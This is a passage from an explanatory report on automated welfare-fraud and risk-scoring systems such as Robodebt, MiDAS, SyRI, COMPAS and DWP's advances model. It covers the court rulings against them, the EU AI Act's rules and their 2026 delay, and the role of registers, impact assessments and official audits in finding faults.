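Appeals corrected individual cases but did not change the rule behind them. When the Australian tribunal rejected a debt calculated by averaging, the department recalculated that person's debt but kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so lawyers for later claimants could not easily find them. In Michigan, agency managers complained about judges who criticised MiDAS, and a senior official in the hearing system put pressure on those judges, according to a newspaper report that Gilman cites.

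Financial measures of success also concealed the errors, because an agency that judges itself by the money it recovers will look more successful when innocent people pay. The government expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. Michigan's annual income from penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million.

### Administration or automation?

One view is that these were failures of administration in which computers were incidental. A clerk could average a year's income by hand, and lawyers had objected to the method before anybody built the system. The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) fit this view. Only two of the 57 deal mainly with automated decisions, and two more with data matching. Most of the others concern matters such as legal advice, budget proposals, debt collection and the duties of public servants.

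The Dutch case also supports this view, because officials and courts applied the harshest rule themselves. Secrecy also came more from management than from technical complexity. Robodebt's rule was division by 26, which anyone can understand, although Gilman describes fraud detection algorithms as "black boxes". People could not object to the rule because the debt notices did not explain it and the Cabinet proposal had left it out.

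The other view is that automation made the scale and speed possible, and the figures for Australia and Michigan support it. Under Robodebt, the Australian department went from about 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week. At the old pace, it would have needed more than 21 years to reach 433,000 people, and would have reached only a small fraction of them by the time of the tribunal's first decisions. In Michigan, suspected fraud rose fivefold in one year while the agency was cutting staff. Automation also removed the people most likely to notice a problem, since an investigator who phones ten employers and finds that seven of the accused did nothing wrong will probably tell someone.

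Wrongful accusations on this scale did not require automation. Robodebt's online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff, and the false debts continued. The Dutch authority accused tens of thousands of parents even though software did not make the final decisions. Instructions that every official must follow can spread an error almost as widely as a program can, though more slowly and at greater cost.

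The administrative view better explains why the accusations were wrong, while the automation view better explains why there were so many before anyone stopped them. The two views also suggest different remedies. Better legal advice would have stopped Robodebt in 2015, but it might not have caught MiDAS's faulty data. Checking a small random sample of cases would have exposed both problems. If Michigan's agency had asked an investigator to properly check 100 randomly chosen automatic findings, an error rate near 93% would have been obvious within weeks. The same test in the Netherlands might have missed the main problem, because an investigator applying the all-or-nothing rule would have marked many ruinous debts as correct.

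### What inquiries leave out

Governments hold inquiries into disasters, so these cases are weak evidence of how often automated checks go wrong. Suppose 200 agencies match income records, three cause scandals, and 30 make smaller mistakes that nobody investigates. The inquiries would look the same if only four agencies matched records and three of them failed. Small losses are especially easy to miss. An agency that wrongly took $40 from each of a million people might never be sued, because few of them would hire a lawyer over $40.

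The same selection makes it hard to tell which of the shared steps mattered most. Many agencies ignore some warnings or put the burden of proof on claimants, and most never cause a scandal of this size. Working out which steps are dangerous would require comparing the disasters with programmes that took the same steps but did less harm.

In Australia, the same department had matched the same kinds of records before 2015 without a comparable scandal. It did far fewer reviews then, 20,000 a year, and staff asked employers for pay details before raising a debt. This rough comparison suggests that checking with employers mattered more than the matching. But nobody appears to have measured how many of the earlier debts were wrong, and with so few reviews, even a high error rate might not have attracted much attention.

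## Court rulings and legislation

Courts rarely measure how often a system is wrong. Judges decide whether an authority broke a particular law, based on the evidence the parties present, so they may stop an accurate system or allow an inaccurate one.

### Privacy and secrecy: SyRI

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) linked records from Dutch tax, benefit, police and other authorities to find people who might be committing fraud. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, describe how a project worked:

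1. The participating authorities and the welfare ministry chose a set of risk indicators.
2. A foundation called the Information Bureau replaced names with codes, combined the data and compared them with the indicators.
3. The bureau restored the identities of suspicious cases and sent their files to the ministry.
4. The ministry analysed the files further, and the participating authorities received notifications about people worth investigating.

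The government published a few example indicators for SyRI, such as a sharp rise in a bank balance within a year. It kept the actual indicators, the algorithm and the ministry's method secret, even from the judges, so outsiders can't tell whether SyRI used fixed rules or trained models. The court saw no sign of deep learning or data mining, but noted that the law allowed both.

Six organisations, including a large trade union, sued the state. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with private life only in accordance with the law, for a legitimate purpose, and as far as necessary in a democratic society. The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate purpose and that using new technology for it made sense. But it found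 no fair balance between that purpose and the intrusion. Authorities could combine 17 broad categories of data, and nobody had to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or reported them as a risk. The state had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods, and the court saw a danger that the system would make links based on poverty or migration background.

The judges ruled on the SyRI legislation, so they did not need to know how many honest people the system flagged, and the state's secrecy would have kept them from finding out. They identified a risk of discrimination but did not measure whether any had occurred. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think the judgment's immediate effects are limited because it depends on the circumstances of the case. A government could pass a narrower law, explain its system better, and still use a model that is wrong just as often.

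### Due process: *State v. Loomis*

Wisconsin's supreme court was much more willing to accept a secret formula. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, because the company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret, and because the scores described groups of offenders instead of him and took his sex into account.

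The court rejected these arguments in 2016. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the scores, that the judge had other reasons for the sentence, and that including sex made the scores more accurate.

The first of these answers is weak, because someone can confirm that all the inputs are correct without learning whether the software processes them correctly. A Dutch defendant could have checked all his OxRec inputs and still not known that the program had swapped two formulas.

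The court limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may not rely on the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must explain which other factors support the sentence. The report containing the scores must also warn them that the formula is secret, that some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and that nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Judges learn from these warnings that a score may be wrong, but not by how much. The court made no finding about error rates.

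### Access to benefits: the South African grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month (about US$23) to people with no other support. From April 2022 people could apply only online, and software checked their bank accounts and government databases. One rule counted any bank deposit as income, including loans and money held for someone else. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022.

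In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It found that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and social security.

Some eligible people may never have managed to apply online, so the fall in recipients doesn't show how often the checks were wrong. But the government had estimated the target group at about 18.3 million people, and the grant was reaching fewer than a third of them. The objection to the deposit rule doesn't depend on an error rate, because the rule treats a loan as income even when the software works perfectly. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in August 2026.

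### Access to source code: BOSCO

Spain's BOSCO also applies fixed rules. Electricity companies use this government software to check which customers qualify for a discount on their bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for transparency, found that BOSCO rejected some people who were entitled to the discount, and asked for the source code. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two lower courts upheld the refusal.

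In September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio access to BOSCO's code. It held that the right to official information covers software that determines people's entitlements, and that neither of the government's objections justified withholding the code. The court did not decide whether BOSCO had wrongly refused anyone.

Source code is especially useful for a system like BOSCO, because a reader can compare each rule with the law. It would reveal less about a trained model such as Rotterdam's, because code alone doesn't show how often its flags are wrong.

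### Discrimination: the French case and the British equality duty

In October 2024, 15 organisations, including the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, asked France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to stop the family benefits fund CNAF from scoring claimants. They argue that the fund breaches data protection law by processing far more personal data than its aim justifies. They also argue that the score discriminates, because it can be higher for people who are poor, unemployed, or both disabled and working.

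Error rates could matter more here than in the other cases. Under European equality law, a practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage can still be lawful if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A fund defending its score on this basis would need to show how many mistakes the extra checks find and whether a less unequal method would find nearly as many. The obvious evidence would be hit rates for each group, compared with a random sample.

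British law can require an authority to look for evidence of bias itself. *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020) concerned live facial recognition, which is not risk scoring. The Court of Appeal did not find that the software was biased by race or sex, but it held that the police had breached the public sector equality duty because they had never tried to establish whether it was. The same duty applies to DWP, which has published some ratios for its advances model.

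Counsel, a magazine for barristers, suggested in 2025 that claimants might use those ratios in a discrimination claim. It listed other possible grounds, such as a failure to give adequate reasons. It pointed to a 1998 law that lets computers make benefit decisions but presumes that a human is responsible for them.

### Which scores the AI Act covers

Most of these rulings came years after the systems went into use. The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead sets conditions that developers and agencies must meet before a "high-risk" system goes into use. Its high-risk list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes systems that assess a person's risk of offending.

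The list doesn't mention benefit fraud checks by name. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, are meant to clear up such questions. The Commission gives examples from its guidance in *Essential Services* and *Law Enforcement*:

| Use of an AI system | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Flagging benefit applications for a fraud check by a caseworker | High-risk |
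| Scoring the chance of reoffending for police, probation, prisons or criminal courts | High-risk |
| Forecasting where burglaries will happen, without naming anyone | Not high-risk |
| Sending a benefit application to the right office | Not high-risk |
| Summarising medical reports that a caseworker must also review | Exempt as a narrow preparatory task |

The Commission treats fraud flags as high-risk because they determine who faces further scrutiny, delay or possible refusal. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency had argued that wrongly selecting someone does not disadvantage them when a human makes the final decision.

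The list mostly omits tax audits. A recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act, says that systems for tax authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. In Europe, a model that selected ordinary tax returns for audit would therefore probably not have to meet the high-risk duties, but one that scored claims for a tax credit might have to, because the credit could count as a benefit.

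Agencies that use a high-risk system must monitor it, keep its logs, tell the people affected that it is in use, and assign competent people to oversee it. Most public bodies must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Developers must manage risks, examine their data for possible bias and document how the system works. An agency that builds its own model has both sets of duties.

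The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no maximum error rate, and it doesn't specify which fairness criterion a model must meet, such as calibration or equal error rates. An agency could meet all its duties with a model whose false positive rates differ greatly between groups, if it can justify the differences under equality law.

### The ban on predicting crime from profiling alone

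The EU AI Act has banned some crime predictions since February 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban covers AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Profiling means automatically analysing personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Police would break this rule if they used AI to score every resident of a city by nationality, address and debts, with nothing linking those residents to a crime.

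The ban does not apply when a system supports a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. The Commission thinks an earlier conviction or detention on suspicion of a crime can supply those facts. Most reoffending scores used in courts, prisons and probation would therefore be high-risk but legal. The ban also does not cover forecasts about places or predictions of administrative offences, so a benefit agency could score claims for ordinary overpayments.

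The word "solely" could make the ban easy to evade, since police might add one trivial fact to a profile. To prevent this, the Commission's guidelines require any additional elements to be real, substantial and meaningful. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum wrote that no regulator had announced any action under any of the Act's bans, including this one.

### The 2026 delay

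Agencies were due to start meeting the high-risk duties on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Legislators said technical standards and national supervisors were not ready.

For systems already in use before 2 December 2027, the duties will normally apply only if their design changes significantly after that date, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefit agency that introduces a model on 1 December 2027 could have 32 months to comply, while one that introduces a newly designed model a day later would have to comply at once.

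The extra time applies to a system's design, so it also covers copies supplied later. A company that supplies a scoring system to one city before the deadline can supply the same unchanged system to other cities in 2029 without having to meet the new requirements until August 2030. An agency that regularly retrains its model would have to work out whether retraining counts as a significant change.

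### Using sensitive data to look for bias

European data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion and other sensitive matters, which makes it harder to test for bias. The original AI Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment replaces that provision with Article 4a, which extends the permission to agencies that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems. The European Union justifies this partly on the grounds that biased risk scores for permits or licences can shut groups out of public services.

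The Commission wanted to allow the use of sensitive personal data to correct bias wherever this was necessary, but legislators restored the "strict necessity" test, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). An agency must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also limit access, record its reasons and delete the data when it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

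Two of these conditions could make independent checks harder. The first bars other parties from receiving or accessing the sensitive data, so an agency could not give it to reporters or outside researchers. Amsterdam's arrangement, in which officials ran the reporters' tests and returned only totals, seems to fit this rule much more easily. The second requires the data to be deleted, which makes old tests harder to repeat. Amsterdam struggled to reproduce its own results even without such a rule.

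Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the amendment does not require anyone to look for bias. The Act's other rules will still require developers of high-risk systems to do so, but an agency using a lower-risk system may choose not to.

### What counts as AI

All these duties depend on whether a tool is an "AI system". The definition, included in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers machine-based systems that are designed to work with some autonomy and that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A recital adds that this inference must go beyond basic data processing. The recital also excludes systems based on rules defined only by humans.

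The Dutch justice inspectorate decided that OxRec is an AI system because its designers trained it on prisoners' records labelled with whether each prisoner later reoffended. It decided that the three points tables for sexual offences are not AI systems, because people devised their rules. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, find this distinction unconvincing.

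The best argument for excluding OxRec is that it uses Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s. Researchers chose which facts to include and how to combine them, and the computer only calculated how much weight each should get. A neural network might also identify patterns that researchers had not specified, such as young defendants with many convictions forming a separate risk group.

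But the same argument would exclude some methods that computer scientists call machine learning. A simple spam filter, for instance, may also only estimate weights within a structure that people chose. Bijlsma and colleagues add that researchers tend to distinguish the two fields by purpose, using classical statistics to explain and machine learning to predict. OxRec was built to predict. The Commission's guidelines exclude very simple predictions, such as estimating tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, but OxRec combines too many factors to fit that exception.

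The three points tables are also based on statistical research. Bijlsma and colleagues think the exclusion for rules defined by humans was probably meant for operations such as a database search that lists last month's customers, so it may not apply to these tables. But an officer can fill in some such tools on paper, and a paper form is not a machine-based system. The Act might therefore cover a table only when it is used on a computer, even though the paper version gives the same score.

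A broad definition would bring everyday statistics in schools, banks and hospitals under the Act, while a narrow one could leave out scores that affect people's liberty, even though the Act lists that use as high-risk. Bijlsma and colleagues expect the EU's Court of Justice to settle the question and do not choose between the two themselves.

Even a broad definition of AI would probably leave out simple rules written by officials. Robodebt divided a year's income by 26, and MiDAS treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. The AI Act's high-risk duties probably would not have applied to European agencies using these rules, but they probably would have applied to the Dutch childcare benefits model. The definition therefore depends on how a system was made, which is a poor guide to how much harm it can do.

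### Rules on automated decisions

Data protection law covers both fixed rules and trained models. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and laws that authorise such decisions and protect the people affected. MiDAS's automatic fraud findings would have needed one of these exceptions. Robodebt is harder to classify because an officer handled debts like Deanna Amato's, though he could do little except apply the average.

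The Hague court agreed that a SyRI notification could significantly affect someone, but left open whether Article 22 applied. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Having an official make the final decision therefore may not exempt an agency from Article 22. A court would need to know how much the score influenced the official, which researchers have found difficult to measure.

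Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces this general prohibition with a more permissive rule. Organisations may let software make significant decisions about people if they inform those people and allow them to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data. These rules apply only where no human is meaningfully involved, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. A DWP caseworker who examines a flagged advance request without seeing the score is probably meaningfully involved in the decision to pay or refuse it. But no caseworker takes part in the decision to flag the request and pause the payment, and it is debatable whether a short delay is significant enough to trigger the safeguards.

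The United States has no general federal equivalent. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, sets rules for federal agencies whose "high-impact" AI is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. The agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. The memorandum replaced one from 2024 that had also required agencies to assess effects on fairness and reduce algorithmic discrimination. M-25-21 can apply to a trained model at the IRS, but not to a state court that uses COMPAS or a state agency that runs a system like MiDAS.

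## Registers, impact assessments and official audits

People can challenge a risk score in court only if they know it exists. Governments have tried three ways of catching faults earlier. Registers are public lists in which agencies describe their algorithms. Impact assessments are questionnaires that an agency completes before using an algorithm. In official audits, people from outside the agency inspect its records. The important questions about each method are what the agency must reveal, who checks that information, whether a bad result can stop the system, and which faults the method has caught.

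### Registers

The Dutch government set up its Algorithm Register after the childcare benefits scandal. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) covered 70 public bodies, which reported 433 AI systems in current or past use. Only about 22 of them (5%) were in the register. This percentage overstates the gap, because many of the 433 were experiments and agencies did not have to register every system. But DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) put the number in regular use at 120, so about 100 of those must have been missing. The Court of Audit also warned that agencies have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. In August 2025 the cabinet acknowledged that slow registration still left high-risk systems without adequate oversight, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI en algoritmerisico's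 Nederland* (2025).

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, introduced in 2021, is a form that public bodies fill in and publish. Hardly any did so until the government told departments in 2024 that they had to. Civil Service World counted 125 records in April 2026, all but nine published since the start of 2025. The requirement is set out in government guidance but is not yet law.

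DWP published its entry for the Universal Credit advances model in December 2025, three and a half years after the model went live. The entry explains what the model is for and how caseworkers review the requests it flags. DWP withheld 17 fields, including how many requests the model scores, what data DWP trained it on, and whether those data are complete and representative, which a reader would need to know to judge the risk of bias. On sensitive characteristics, the entry only links to the fairness figures DWP had released five months earlier.

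Even a complete entry can describe only the faults that the agency knows about. A full and honest entry for OxRec, written by the Dutch probation service in 2019, would have described the formulas as their designers intended, because nobody had noticed that the software swapped two of them. Neither register gives anyone the power to stop a system.

### Would disclosure help fraudsters?

DWP withheld the 17 fields under an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act for information that could hamper the prevention or detection of crime. It argues that fraudsters could use the details to avoid its checks. This is convincing for some details. For example, if an agency disclosed that it checked only requests above £500, fraudsters would request slightly less.

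The argument is much weaker for some of the fields that DWP left out. The model's version number, for example, would probably be of little use to a fraudster. DWP's published fairness figures already show which kinds of claimant the model flags least often, and that information is far more useful to a fraudster.

Departments could also keep details from the public while letting an independent checker see the inputs, test the model and publish only the results. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Civil Service World's sister publication that the register's exemptions come from freedom of information law, but without its safeguards. Someone refused a document under that law can complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, but there is no appeal against a blank field in the register, so departments risk "marking their own homework".

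Some evidence suggests that an outside check can increase disclosure. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, examined 51 freedom of information requests about DWP's fraud detection, made since 2018 through a public website. DWP answered 7 in full and 24 in part, refused 16, and said it did not hold the information requested in the other 4. In four cases it released documents only after the requester had complained to the Commissioner. It released one privacy assessment of the advances model three times, heavily redacted at first and much less so the third time.

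DWP had therefore initially withheld more than it later thought necessary. Outside checks do not always favour disclosure, though, and DWP cited an earlier ruling by the Commissioner to defend its redactions to the same document. Its handling of a bias analysis written in February 2024 is harder to defend. DWP refused requests for the analysis in two replies, then gave a partly redacted copy to someone else that August. Releasing that copy was a mistake if the analysis would have helped fraudsters, and otherwise DWP had no reason to refuse the other requests.

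### Canada's questionnaire

Canada requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they automate decisions. The assessment is a questionnaire with weighted answers, and the total score places the system at one of four levels. The level mainly determines which safeguards the department must adopt, rather than whether it can use the system.

In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied the assessment of a model that sorts visitor visa applications by complexity. The model can find an applicant eligible without an officer's help, but only officers can refuse applicants, and they do not see the model's analysis. Like a fraud score, the model determines who gets closer scrutiny.

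The assessment has 65 questions about risk, and only nine ask for a written explanation. It put the model at level 2, "moderate", which requires a peer review, basic bias tests and quarterly reviews, among other safeguards. The department says it has a process for bias testing, but much of the documentation is not public, so readers cannot learn what the process found. The National Research Council, another federal body, carried out the peer review. It praised the method and suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept its decision trees because they are easier to explain. The reviewers mostly looked at the modelling and not at how officers decide.

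The department rated the effect on people's rights as "little to no impact", partly because the model can only approve applications. This reasoning is weak because such a model can still expose one group to more wrongful refusals than another. Suppose 800 eligible people apply from each of two countries, and the model approves 600 from the first and 300 from the second. If officers then wrongly refuse 10% of the remaining eligible applicants, they refuse 20 from the first country and 50 from the second. Das and colleagues had no data to test whether this happens in Canada.

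Researchers collected about 3,200 posts from Reddit forums on Canadian immigration, and roughly 5% were clearly about visitor visas. Applicants compared waiting times and tried to guess how much money they needed in the bank. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and feared that another refusal would count against them. The posts suggest that publishing the assessment had not answered the questions applicants cared about most. They do not show that the model makes mistakes, because officers make the refusals and people with problems are more likely to post.

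### Dutch assessments

In 2021, researchers at Utrecht University designed a more open-ended questionnaire, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, for the Dutch interior ministry. A project team discusses why it wants an algorithm, which data and methods it will use, how officials will act on the output, and which rights are at stake. Written reasoning gives an auditor more to examine than ticked boxes do, but the assessors are still mostly the people who want the system. It is unclear whether the questionnaire has ever stopped a system from going ahead.

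Privacy assessments have more legal force, because data protection law requires them for high-risk uses of personal data. The Dutch tax authority shut down its childcare benefits model in July 2020, after more than seven years of use, because the model did not comply with that law. Among other failings, the privacy assessment had not described the risks and safeguards well enough, according to *Algoritmes getoetst*, a 2022 report by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer).

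### What the Dutch auditors found

*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (*Algoritmes getoetst*), published by the Netherlands Court of Audit in 2022, reports that only three of the nine met all the court's basic requirements. These three were simple systems, such as one that matches traffic fines to number plates. The court had drawn up the requirements in 2021 because the government had no such list. For the audit, it chose algorithms with a large effect on citizens or a high risk of irresponsible use.

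Three of the other six failed mainly on computer security, because the agencies could not show who was able to change the algorithm or see its data. The remaining three had wider problems. The agency responsible for identity documents had outsourced the software that checks passport photos and could not verify that it worked properly, so it could not rule out that the software rejected some groups' photos more often. The police used past crime data to forecast where crime would occur and had not checked the forecasts for bias, although past over-policing could distort them, as in the Oakland simulation.

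Meeting the requirements does not prove that an algorithm is accurate or fair. The auditors checked whether each agency had taken steps to control the risks, but did not compare error rates between groups. Most of the agencies had not tested for bias either, so the auditors could not rule it out.

The Netherlands Court of Audit can criticise a system but cannot stop its use. The minister responsible for digital policy asked each department's own information and privacy officers whether the six algorithms that failed the court's audit were safe to keep using while the problems were being fixed. They said yes, and she accepted their answer. *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) calls the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". The court also noted that stopping a system has drawbacks. After a minister halted a promising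 scan for misuse of care budgets because it lacked a legal basis, staff had to do more work by hand and received fewer warnings of misuse.

The court now examines about three algorithms a year, according to the interior ministry's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). At that rate, it would need about 40 years to examine the 120 AI systems in regular use in 2024.

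One of the Algemene Rekenkamer's 2026 audits, *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, examined the police again. It covered iTrechter, which searches data from number-plate cameras and other sensors for patterns that suggest crime, leaving officers to decide which hits to follow up. The audit found that the police at least partly controlled most of the 48 risks it tested. A prosecutor has to approve each search profile, and no profile may run for more than a year. These rules come closer to a power to stop a system than anything in the registers. But the police do not generally track what the hits lead to, so nobody can calculate an overall hit rate.

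The police had also never carried out the privacy assessment that the law requires. The court had found the same omission in the crime forecasting system four years earlier. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of answers to MPs, the court added that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination. The police had not explicitly justified the personal data they used in about half the profiles the court examined.

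These audits weaken the case for secrecy, because auditors have seen inside the systems without publishing anything that fraudsters could use. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) found that the algorithms it examined were not black boxes. The passport photo software had become a black box to the agency, though, because the agency's contract with the supplier contained no clear agreements about the algorithm.

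### Auditors and MPs in Britain

Britain's National Audit Office had a part in the advances model's history from the beginning. Its 2020 report on fraudulent advances prompted DWP to introduce new controls, including the model. The NAO and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then pressed DWP about bias. Currie and Spring trace most of the later events:

- In November 2022, six months after the model went live, the committee reported that DWP had tested its effects on protected groups, with inconclusive results that it had not published.
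- In July 2023 the NAO disclosed that tests before the launch had found some evidence of bias in some of the models, affecting older claimants.
- In December 2023 the committee asked DWP to consider whether its models delayed or reduced legitimate claims, and for whom.
- In December 2024 the Guardian reported on the bias analysis that DWP had released to a member of the public in August.
- In 2025 the committee complained that DWP had not given MPs its 2024 assessment, apparently the same document.
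- In July 2025 DWP published fairness figures itself.

DWP had promised to publish its analyses in its 2023-24 annual report, according to the Public Law Project, but told the committee that it did not want to give more detail on how it would prevent unfair effects. The committee probably deserves much of the credit for the figures that were eventually published, since it secured the promise and kept raising it. But the press and freedom of information requesters were also pressing for disclosure, so it is hard to separate their effects from the committee's, and none of them could make DWP suspend the model.

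The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA) had better access than the requesters because DWP showed it classified material, some of it during a visit. A confidential check like this could answer the secrecy argument, but the IMA published no test results. It also drew on reports by the NAO and the Information Commissioner, and on DWP's fairness assessment and register entry. The register entry repeats the assessment's conclusion, so the two DWP documents amount to one assurance from the department under review. The IMA could have published how often the model flags EU citizens compared with British ones. A fraudster would learn little more from that than from DWP's existing figures for all foreign nationals.

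### Who finds the faults

Rotterdam's city audit office warned in 2021 that the welfare fraud model might be using inputs such as sex and neighbourhood, according to Compact, a consultancy magazine. Other official bodies also made early findings about several of the best-known failures:

| System and fault | In use from | Early outside finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits model: used nationality | April 2013 | Data protection authority, 2020 | Stopped July 2020 |
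| Robodebt: averaged income | July 2015 | Appeals tribunal, by May 2017 | Stopped November 2019 |
| Rotterdam: doubtful inputs | 2017 | City audit office, 2021 | Suspended 2021 |
| OxRec: swapped formulas | 2018 | Justice inspectorate, July 2025 | Paused February 2026 |
| British advances model: bias affecting older claimants | May 2022 | NAO, reporting DWP's own tests, July 2023 | Still in use |

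These findings took between 14 months and about seven years. No published register entry revealed any of the faults, though this is a harsh test because several of the systems started before the registers existed. The advances model is a fairer test, but its register entry appeared only after reports from auditors, MPs and the press, and after DWP's own figures.

The bodies in the table could demand records or hear appeals. In some other cases, such as COMPAS, journalists reported the problem first. More often, journalists followed up on an official warning and showed how large the problem was, as Lighthouse Reports did in Rotterdam and Sweden.

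Legal access does not guarantee a correct finding. Australia's Ombudsman effectively cleared Robodebt after officials misled him. Nothing suggests that DWP misled the IMA, but outsiders cannot tell whether an unpublished review was careful or credulous. The table includes only faults that somebody eventually found, so the typical delay may be longer than it shows.

Registers may still help by showing other people what to look for. Currie and Spring found that requests to DWP usually followed a brief mention of a system in an official document, and that in the early years people who asked for a specific document did better than those who asked general questions. Without such leads, requests can be slow. VATupdate's *Documents on the use and operation of the Tax and Customs Administration* (2023) reports that the Dutch investigative programme Argos obtained fourteen documents on tax and benefit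 algorithms almost a year after the first part of its request was answered. A register entry that listed every bias test and privacy assessment by title and date would let requesters ask for specific documents, and would reveal very little to fraudsters.
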